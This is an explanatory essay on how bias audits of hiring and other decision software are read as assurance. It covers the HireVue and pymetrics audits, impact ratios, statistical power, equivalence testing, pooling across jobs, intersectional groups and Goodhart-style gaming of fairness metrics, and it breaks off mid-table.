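# Bias audits as grounds for deployment: how a test for unfairness comes to be read as assurance

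## What a bias audit is and what it means to rely on one

A bias audit examines decision-making software for differences in how it treats groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. Employers, lenders, courts and public agencies use such software to help decide whom to interview, lend to or investigate. Some order an audit because the law requires it, as New York City's does for certain hiring tools, and others because customers or critics have asked for one. Either way, people often take a clean result as a reason to buy the software and use it.

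In spring 2020 HireVue, a US company that sells video-interview software to employers, hired a consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), to audit assessments that score early-career candidates on qualities such as adaptability and willingness to learn. Employers use the scores to rank candidates. They interview the top group, reject the bottom group, and have a person review the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and HireVue (2021) quoted that conclusion in a press release. HireVue named no customer that had bought the software because of the audit, but HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a trade-press article from 2026, says most employers ask the vendor whether the tool has been audited, get a report that says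 it passed, and move on. HRD cites no survey for "most", so it is uncertain how common this is.

### The terms

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends decisions about people. Bias detection is any method that looks for differences in such a system's outcomes or errors between groups. A bias audit is narrower. It is a bounded examination for such differences, which the examiner reports to someone other than the people who built the system. An engineer who checks her own model is doing bias detection, but the same check is an audit if a separate team runs it and reports to the board. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, and adds that an audit must target a specific system and aim for accountability.

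Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, which takes more than finding no faults. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the word for the process that produces this confidence, and lists the bias audit as one of several techniques that organisations need to combine.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "audit". The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) points out that it covers two quite different activities. The compliance audit comes from accountancy, where an auditor checks that a company's statements are free from fraud or error so that investors can rely on them. The bias audit comes from social science, where researchers submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs. This method is good at detecting discrimination but does not certify its absence, though a reader who hears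 "audited" and thinks of company accounts will assume it does. Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, told HR Brew for *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the field lacked even a common nomenclature.

### What auditors measure

Most hiring audits start from the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. In ORCAA's illustration, 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, so the ratio for women is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. If 75% of men pass, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when fewer than 60% of women pass, so a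 tool that passes 61% of women satisfies the rule even though it rejects 39% of women and 25% of men.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US employers have used for about fifty years to check hiring tests. Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), called it a "rule of thumb" that does not guarantee a tool is unbiased, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The EEOC has proposed to rescind them, and an agency agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray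 Area'* (Maurer, 2026) nonetheless advised employers to keep analysing their hiring for adverse impact.

Selection rates leave out who deserved to be selected. Comparing error rates between groups brings that back in. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women, and 60 in each group could do the job well:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suited to the job | 60 | 60 |
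| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Suited to the job but rejected | 15 | 30 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the tool rejects a quarter of the suitable men and half of the suitable women. It keeps the selection rates equal by selecting more unsuitable women. The best-known comparison of error rates between groups comes from criminal justice. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts how ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, examined scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend and showed that they falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

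An error-rate comparison requires a record of outcomes, and in hiring that record is incomplete because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. In an interview with HRD, Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, suggests advancing a small random sample of candidates the tool would have screened out and tracking how they do. Without a step like this, an auditor of a hiring tool has mostly selection rates to work with.

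### Who does the auditing

The access a company gives an auditor limits what the auditor can find. *Who Audits the Auditors?* distinguishes between in-house teams, paid contractors and outsiders with no contract. In-house teams have the best access, often before release, and are well placed to get a problem fixed, but companies seldom publish what these teams find. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the public learned of this only later, from a Reuters reporter.

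What a contracted auditor can examine depends on what the client provides. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation of one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models directly. The academics who audited pymetrics, another hiring vendor, got source code and data. Both engagements were called audits. Brookings also notes that a contractor who depends on selling audits has a reason not to disappoint the buyer, and that an algorithmic auditor who wrongly clears a system is usually not liable, whereas a negligent accountant can be.

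Outsiders choose their own targets and publish what they like, but Birhane and colleagues describe external auditors who struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs and who risk retaliation from the company once they publish. Paid auditors also complain about access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and reports that providers find a lack of information a barrier to their work. It also says that the quality of what they sell is "currently unclear".

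### Three statements that people run together

Someone who cites an audit in favour of a system could mean any of these:

- "We tested." This reports an activity. It would be true even if the results had been terrible.
- "We found no difference above this size in these data." This reports a finding, and it has blanks to fill: which groups, which measure, what threshold, whose records, from when.
- "The system is fair enough to use." This is a judgement. It needs the finding, and also a view on how much difference is tolerable, a reason to think the data resemble the people the system will meet, and some idea of what the organisation would do instead.

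In its audit of HireVue, ORCAA worded its findings carefully and limited their scope. Under its criteria, an impact ratio above 0.8, with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, means "no evidence of practically significant adverse impact". ORCAA examined pre-built assessments but not the custom ones that HireVue designs around a client's own measures, such as sales. It asked whether the scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers do the job well. It relied on HireVue's account of which fixes were in place. It also warned that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, though HireVue called it "a representative use case" in its press release.

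ORCAA also described HireVue's rule for releasing an assessment. HireVue holds one back if the evidence of adverse impact is both practically significant (the gap is large) and statistically significant (chance is an unlikely explanation, at the 5% level). If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue advises clients not to use the assessment to disqualify people, and works to monitor the problem, reduce it or gather more data. This rule is a deployment gate, a check that a system must pass before it is used. The statistics don't determine how strict the gate is, so a more cautious company could withhold the product on the same inconclusive evidence.

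The UK government's introduction puts methods for measuring bias under one kind of technical standard, and the question of what audit result would be acceptable "in order for me to safely deploy this system" under another. Its companion guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), has an invented example in which the difference matters. A buyer asks for a bias audit of a tool that scores CVs, and learns that the tool may disadvantage applicants with disabilities. The buyer goes ahead anyway, but sends applicants who declare a disability to manual review, and the supplier commits to a new audit every six months. The remedy is doubtful because it relies on applicants declaring a disability to a prospective employer, but the reasoning is sound in form. The buyer learned of a specific problem and set conditions to match, so the bad result did not settle the decision by itself, and a good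 result would not have settled it either.

Actual documents are often less careful. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for employers and candidates, reports that the company undergoes an annual independent audit and adds that this "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit can be evidence about compliance but cannot ensure it. A buyer also has to ask whose data the auditor used. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2024) pools data on applicants from several employers across the country, so an employer that uses it relies largely on data about other companies' applicants.

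### Spoiled measures and over-read measures

Critics of fairness metrics often cite Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities start using it for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

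Applied to bias audits, the law describes a vendor that has to reach a ratio of 0.8 and so adjusts whatever raises it, whether or not applicants are treated more fairly. Some of these adjustments are harmless or even helpful. HireVue drops variables that correlate strongly with race, gender or age and predict little about the job, which could improve both the ratio and the tool's fairness. The harm comes from adjustments that improve the ratio without making the tool fairer.

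Even when nobody games the audit and a competent auditor computes the right ratio from good data, the employer can conclude more than the ratio supports. Bana gave HRD the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, and so looks balanced on average. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined positions at pymetrics separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of them.

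Gaming and over-reading need different remedies. An auditor can counter gaming by keeping the details of the test from the company and checking the data for manipulation, as Brookings recommends. Neither precaution helps with over-reading, in which people use a sound measure to justify decisions it doesn't support.

In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) discuss organisations that benefit from this mistake. Audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, means claiming credit for an audit that does not support the claim. In the version on the German Marshall Fund's website, they warn that inadequate audits can "create a permission structure around poorly designed or implemented AI". In other words, a weak audit can miss a problem and also give managers, customers and regulators a reason to stop looking for one.

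Their examples come largely from neighbouring fields. Google once submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company over its services during the same period. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit was scathing, and the company still promised to adopt only some of the proposals, so a company can gain credit for commissioning an audit even when the report is unfavourable. These cases make the mechanism believable but do not establish how often a bias audit has led an organisation to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. The ICLR Blogposts essay *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues more broadly that audits deliver legitimacy without justice, but it relies on argument and a few contested case histories.

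### Why people want audits anyway

The alternative to an audited tool is often an unaudited one or a manager reading CVs. Brookings cites a pooled analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, and human prejudice is hard to inspect or correct. Vendors all advertise unbiased models, so a buyer has little besides an audit to tell them apart. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, says rigorous audits before and after deployment can help an employer decide whether to adopt a tool. Audits also uncover problems. HireVue's system used to set aside about 5% of video answers for human scoring because they contained too little to score, and an analysis prompted by the ORCAA audit found that this happened at different rates across ethnic groups. A major reason was that minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I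 don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates' answers went to a human. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates' scores went up or down.

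## What a clean result can and cannot show

An honest, competent auditor can find no adverse impact in a tool and still be wrong. The auditor may have too few applicants to detect a difference, or may average results over many jobs and hide a difference in one. The tool may also satisfy the measure the auditor chose but fail another. Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies, but a reader of a clean result needs to know which problems the auditor dealt with.

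### Too few applicants

The people who apply for a job differ from month to month, so a tool's selection rates rise and fall by chance. To check whether chance could explain a gap between two groups, auditors commonly use the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

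Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is at least 1.96, the auditor calls the gap statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

Suppose that in the long run a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. The true impact ratio is 0.76, so the tool falls short of the four-fifths rule. The auditor has records for 400 white applicants and 60 Black applicants. The expected gap is 12 percentage points and the standard error is about 6.9 points, which gives a z of about 1.7, too small to be statistically significant. Because samples vary, the gap will sometimes be large enough for the test to detect, but only about 41% of the time. This is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a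 difference of this size if one exists. The other 59% of the time, an auditor who does the work correctly will find no significant difference.

If 200 of the 400 white applicants pass, the gap is statistically significant only when 21 or fewer of the 60 Black applicants pass. If 22 pass, the measured ratio is 0.73, well below 0.8, but the gap is still not significant (z = 1.93).

These numbers would meet ORCAA's minimum sample sizes in its audit of HireVue. Looking only at the ratio instead of significance doesn't solve the problem, because the measured ratio would exceed 0.8 by chance about 38% of the time. Under its release rule, HireVue would usually release an assessment like this one, though sometimes with a warning to clients.

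With about 200 Black applicants instead of 60, power rises to 80%, the level researchers usually aim for. Many employers will never have 200 Black applicants for one job. Research on models used in education faces the same shortage. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that researchers in that field rarely hold back more than 2,000 observations for testing, and that low power may explain why some studies find bias where similar ones don't.

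An auditor can also lose statistical power by using the wrong formula, even a standard one. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examine a test for proxy discrimination, where a variable in an insurer's pricing stands in for race. The analyst fits one model of the prices without race and another with it, then checks whether the weight on the suspect variable shifts. The usual formula treats the two fits as independent, although both use the same prices. This overstates the uncertainty, so a real shift can look like noise. Applied to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none of them. The corrected formula found a significant shift at all 34, and at 16 of them the shift also exceeded the 10% minimum Huang and Hooker had set. The data describe zip codes, not individual customers, so this is better evidence about the formula than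 about any particular insurer.

### Finding no gap and showing that the gap is small

An auditor uses the z-test to check whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that there is no gap. If they aren't, the assumption stands, but the auditor hasn't gathered any evidence for it. In the example where 22 of 60 Black applicants pass, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.52 to 1.04. The gap isn't significant because the range includes 1, but the range also includes 0.52, which would mean that the tool selects Black applicants at about half the rate of white ones.

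Equivalence testing starts from the opposite presumption, that the disparity is unacceptable, and the auditor passes the tool only if the data show otherwise. The method comes from drug regulation, where a company has to show that two medicines act alike, not just that no one has detected a difference. Huang and Hooker propose using it for fairness audits, with three possible verdicts. The tool passes if the confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 0.8 and 1.25, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside that band. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass, and the auditor has to collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance.

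This takes a lot of applicants. Suppose a tool is perfectly even-handed and selects 50% of both groups, and the auditor only wants to show that the ratio is above 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 0.8 is 0.223. With n people in each group and a selection rate of s, the standard error of the log ratio is √[2(1 − s)/(ns)], or √(2/n) when s is 50%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the distance has to be about 2.49 standard errors, so:

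n = 2 × (2.49 / 0.223)² ≈ 250 people in each group

To show that the true ratio of selection rates is above 0.8, the auditor needs about 1,000 applicants in each group if the tool selects only 20% of each. The auditor also needs about 1,000 in each if the true rates are 50% and 45%, because their ratio of 0.9 is closer to 0.8 and so harder to distinguish from it. With the 60 Black and 400 white applicants in the earlier example, even a measured ratio of 1.0 would fall just short of showing that the true ratio is above 0.8.

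*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) retested a published finding about demographic bias in language models' decisions. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The data were precise enough to rule out a penalty of the size in question for hiring, but not for lending or triage, where a penalty of that size was "neither detected nor excluded". The 36 comparisons therefore can't all be read as clean results.

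Under equivalence testing, an employer with few applicants could never clear a fair tool, which is a reason to keep "insufficient information" separate from "fail". There are also good reasons to use a test that seldom accuses anyone falsely. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where a false accusation is a serious error, from screening for early signs of trouble, where missing a problem is worse than raising an extra warning. It gives a separate test for each purpose. Both tests start from a tolerance, the largest disparity that someone has decided to accept. In the certifying test, the data may indicate a disparity without showing that it exceeds the tolerance, and the auditor then does not certify a violation. A regulator deciding whether to impose a fine has reason to want this caution. An employer deciding whether to use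 a tool should not treat the regulator's lack of a finding as a clearance.

### Averages across jobs

The obvious way to get more applicants is to combine records from several jobs or employers. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* suggests combining data from several sites for this reason, and New York City's rules for bias audits let a vendor pool the data of several employers. As in Bana's example of warehouse and finance jobs, though, pooling can hide the gap that the auditor is looking for. Here are two jobs with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants each:

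| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 1.20 |
| Second job | 300 (30%) | 450 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 900 (45%) | 950 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

For the first job, the ratio divides by the white selection rate so that the three rows are comparable. The tool selects 150 fewer Black applicants than white applicants for the second job, yet the pooled ratio is 0.95, close to parity, and the pooled gap isn't statistically significant. The tool selects Black applicants at a higher rate for the first job, but that doesn't help those who want the second.

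Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the acceptance rate is 60% for both white and Black applicants in one job and 30% for both in another. If 80% of white applicants apply for the first job and 80% of Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 54% and 36%, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor can avoid this false alarm by calculating the gap within each job and averaging the gaps. But in the average, a gap favouring a group in one job can cancel a gap against it in another, so the auditor also has to report each job separately.

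Reporting results separately for each job means smaller samples, which make bias harder to detect. A vendor with a few large clients can still have enough data to report on every job, but a vendor with hundreds of small jobs can't. For many of those jobs, the accurate verdict will be that there is too little data to tell whether the tool is biased.

### The pymetrics audit of 2020

pymetrics asks applicants to play short computer games that supposedly reveal traits such as attention or appetite for risk. For each client, it has 50 to 100 good employees play the games, and trains a model to recognise applicants who play as they do. Before release it tests the model against the four-fifths rule and, if the model fails, retrains it until one passes.

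In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University, paying for a team of computer scientists there to audit its screening product that summer. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how they tried to protect their independence. pymetrics paid the university the full amount as a grant before seeing any findings. The team could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and it did not tell the company which tests it would run. The lead auditor also agreed not to take a job with a competitor, which Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* explains was a condition of access to the company's code. The contract and budget are public, which is far more than most auditors disclose.

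The main question was the narrow one of whether the source code applies the four-fifths rule as pymetrics' documentation describes. The team also checked whether the models used race or gender as inputs, whether a client could trick the system into releasing a biased model or staff could release one by mistake, and whether the way pymetrics filled in missing data distorted the test.

The auditors read the code and found that it calculated the ratios correctly and didn't train on race or gender. They then tried to get a biased model through by making up data for a client's employees. Every attempt failed, because the code either produced a model that satisfied the rule or stopped. Nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors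 thought was reasonable protection. Some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps in different ways made little difference to the ratios.

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations" they had listed. The limitations were substantial. The team had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups, and not to examine combined groups such as Black women. It also didn't examine whether the games predict performance at work, or audit the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants after release.

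That last exclusion matters because the people in the pre-release test weren't applying for the job in question. pymetrics tested each client's model separately on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. This avoided the problems of small samples and pooling across jobs. But Wilson and colleagues said they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled future applicants. They relied on pymetrics' account of its later checks, which they considered a reasonable safeguard.

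Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the auditors say the company did not change their methods or results. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, criticised the approach for examining only whether a tool works as intended. This is a fair description of the audit, and the auditors would probably agree with it, since they listed what they had left out.

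Frida Polli, the company's chief executive at the time, made a much broader claim. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, she said that before pymetrics releases an algorithm, it gives the employer a report confirming that the algorithm performs above the four-fifths threshold, "so, basically free of bias". She was describing this report, not Northeastern's audit. She compared the check to an emissions test, in which an inspector can measure the exhaust without understanding the engine. The comparison is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but it only works if the people in the test resemble the people who will apply.

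### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined what happened to real applicants. pymetrics gave the researchers its records and had no veto over what they published. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The pooled results look clean. pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published their own pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

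The study then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 (10.6%) of the 772 positions where enough people had reported their race. These 82 positions were relatively popular and received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all those Black applicants made. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was higher, at 30.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is the share of applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

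Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of this. Among the occupational groups in the study, only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants.

Testing 772 positions with a 5% false-alarm rate could produce dozens of significant results by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest and requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136 positions, or 17.6%. They note that this larger figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can investigate one employer at a time. The correction makes far more difference for Hispanic applicants, reducing the count from 46 positions to 6.

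The 690 positions without a finding for Black applicants aren't all clean. The study included positions with as few as 30 applicants who had reported their race, and a test on so few people misses most moderate gaps. Another 974 positions had too little data for the comparison.

Missing data are the biggest weakness. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they left out both applicants and whole positions. They probably did undercount the total number of people affected, but the ratio for any one position could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race fared differently from those who didn't. In 2020 pymetrics told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed the demographic survey. Employers can stop pymetrics from asking, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

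The study has other limits. The researchers counted every score below 0.5 as a rejection, while some employers divided applicants into more tiers. The data don't show who was hired or how good the applicants were. The findings could justify an investigation under US employment law, but they don't establish that an employer broke it. The data also end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics, so a prospective customer can't use them to judge how its current models behave.

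The study and the 2020 audit can both be right. The auditors established that the code applied a certain test to a certain group of people. The researchers measured results for different people, over a period that began before the audit and ended after it. An employer who took the audit as evidence about its own applicants would have been relying on something the auditors had not checked.

### When measures disagree

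As the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women showed, a tool can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another. Often it has to. Suppose that half the applicants in group A are suited to a job, but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because of where the employer advertised:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suited to the job | 500 | 250 |
| Selected | 500 | 250 |
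| Selected and suited | 400 | 200 |
| Share of selected applicants who are suited | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suited applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuited applicants selected | 20% | 6.7% |

Suited applicants are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, and selected applicants from either group are equally likely to be good at the job. The tool is perfectly fair on those two measures. But its impact ratio is 0.5, and an unsuited applicant in group A is three times as likely to be selected as one in group B.

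Better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let b be the share of a group's applicants who are suited, t the share of suited applicants selected, and v the share of selected applicants who are suited. Then the share of unsuited applicants selected is:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

Suppose a tool selects the same share of suited people from two groups, and the people it selects are equally likely to be suited in both. If the groups differ in the share of people who are suited, the tool must select different shares of their unsuited people, unless it never selects an unsuited person. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in work on scores that predict reoffending, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one for risk scores in general. Scores like those ProPublica examined can therefore falsely flag Black defendants more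 often even when flagged defendants of each race are equally likely to reoffend, if the recorded rates of reoffending differ. Huang and Hooker conclude that choosing a measure commits the auditor to a view about what is fair.

To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 in this example while still selecting 500 people from group A, the employer would have to select 400 from group B. At least 150 of them would be unsuited, because group B has only 250 suited applicants. The employer could instead select fewer people from group A and turn away suited applicants. Either choice might be defensible, but a person who reads "passed" can't tell that anyone made it unless the auditor also reports the other measures.

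The example also assumes that the employer knows who is suited, when it usually has only its own past judgements to go on. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand fairness*, by Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, describes an imaginary company with a reputation for not hiring women. Only very strong women apply, and the company, aware of its reputation, makes sure to accept men and women at equal rates. A model trained on these decisions learns to demand more of women. Its selection rates are equal, so an audit of those rates finds nothing. The paper also describes an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates, which gives a ratio of selection rates of 1.0. Two of its three authors work for Eticas, a firm that sells a broader kind of audit, so they have an interest in the shortcomings of the usual one, but both examples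 hold up regardless.

Comparing the applicants with the people who could have applied would help with both cases. The selection rates can't provide that comparison, because they leave out everyone who never applied.

### Groups within groups

Most audits compare women with men and Black applicants with white ones. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 40% of white men, and equal numbers of each apply. It then selects 50% of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios by race and by gender are all 1.0, even though it selects Black women at two-thirds the rate of Black men.

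In the pymetrics data, the test by gender alone is nearly clean, with only 0.6% of women's applications going to positions with adverse impact against women. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%, and both are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase probably comes from the method, since *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* compares each group with the most-selected one, and the highest selection rate among eight groups will tend to be higher than among four. The researchers conclude that the disparities follow race for both men and women. Even so, the result for women alone would have badly misled a Black woman about her chances.

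Testing every combination of traits isn't practical because there are too many groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from a modest European list of three yes-or-no traits, a three-way gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An employer with 100,000 applicants would have fewer than 40 people in the average group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, their test can detect a disadvantage in a group of 35 only if the tool rejects everyone in it, and can't detect one in any smaller group.

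The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to audit many overlapping groups at once. They multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a limit. The weighting makes the estimates manageable, because small groups have the least reliable data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it also lowers the standard for small groups, which are often the ones an audit is meant to protect. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has practically no protection. A tool could pass even if it were wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else.

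The weighting also gives a company a reason not to collect more data on a group its tool serves badly. Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time overall and 15% of the time for some group, and the limit on the weighted gap is 0.05. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the tool passes. If the company recruits more people from the group until they make up 20% of the data, overall accuracy falls to about 72%, the weighted gap rises to about 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.11, and the same tool fails.

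Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard for every group and stating openly who gets the benefit of the doubt. Their "optimist" presumes that the tool meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that it doesn't. Suppose a tool is correct for 70% of the people in a group. If the group has 1,000 people, the optimist would accept the tool against a standard of up to 72%, and the pessimist up to 68%, so they hardly disagree. If it has 60 people, those limits become 80% and 60%. The verdict on a group that small depends mostly on which presumption the auditor chose, and a report that gives only the verdict omits that choice.

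## What happens when the fairness measure becomes the target

Most of the misleading results described so far could arise without anyone trying to pass an audit. Goodhart's law becomes relevant once a vendor adjusts its tool to reach a ratio of 0.8.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that using a measure as a target can go wrong. Their model has a decision maker who cares about a goal, can observe only a measure of it, and accepts any option that scores above a cut-off. A deployment gate fits this model, with fair treatment as the goal, the impact ratio as the measure, and 0.8 as the cut-off.

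- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky error too. A vendor that tests many versions of a tool and keeps the one with the best ratio has probably overestimated that ratio.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Among ordinary hiring tools a higher ratio may well go with fairer treatment. But a tool that passes every applicant has a ratio of 1.0, and leaves the whole decision to the next person in the process, prejudices included.
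- Causal: the decision maker acts on the measure and breaks its connection to the goal. Suppose a screening tool and the interviewers who come after it both undervalue people with career breaks, so the ratio at screening is a good guide to who gets hired. If the employer corrects the tool but not the interviewers, the ratio rises and hiring barely changes.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the measure. A regulator wants fair hiring and a vendor wants sales, so the vendor publishes whichever result makes its tool look best.

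These kinds of Goodhart failure often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional kind "cannot be avoided", because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, nonetheless describes it as probably the easiest to correct, because a statistician can estimate how much of a score is due to luck and discount it by that amount.

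### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose a vendor trains 20 models, all with a true impact ratio of 0.75. It tests each one on a separate sample with a standard error of 0.05, which is about what it would get from 600 men and 600 women if the tool selected half of the men. A model measures 0.80 or more if its error is at least one standard error in the lucky direction, and the chance of that is about 15.9%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is:

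1 − (1 − 0.159)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

If a vendor tests 20 models that each have a true ratio of 0.75, it is almost certain to find one that passes, although none should. Testing only four gives it an even chance. The highest measured ratio among the 20 will be about 0.84 on average.

In practice vendors tend to test all their candidate models on the same people. An unusual sample then helps or hurts every model at once, so their results differ less by chance. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 65%. A bigger sample reduces that chance more. Pymetrics had roughly 5,000 people in each group for men and women when it retrained models until one passed. With groups of 5,000, the standard error is about 0.017, and the chance of a lucky pass in 20 independent tests is only about 4%.

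The remedy is to choose the model on one sample and test it on a fresh one, made up of different people. Luck on the first sample doesn't carry over to the second, so a model with a true ratio of 0.75 again has a 15.9% chance of measuring 0.80 or higher. The vendor can reduce that chance further by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.8, as in equivalence testing. But each fresh sample can be used only once, because a vendor that retrains a failed model and tests it on the same people is again selecting for luck.

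Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) demonstrated the problem in *D-Hacking*, using mortgage records from Boston. The title is short for discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher reruns an analysis in different ways until a result is statistically significant. Black and colleagues used the software toolkit Fairlearn to train four types of model to select men and women at more similar rates. They did this for ten random splits of the records into training and test sets.

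| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions (percentage points) | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
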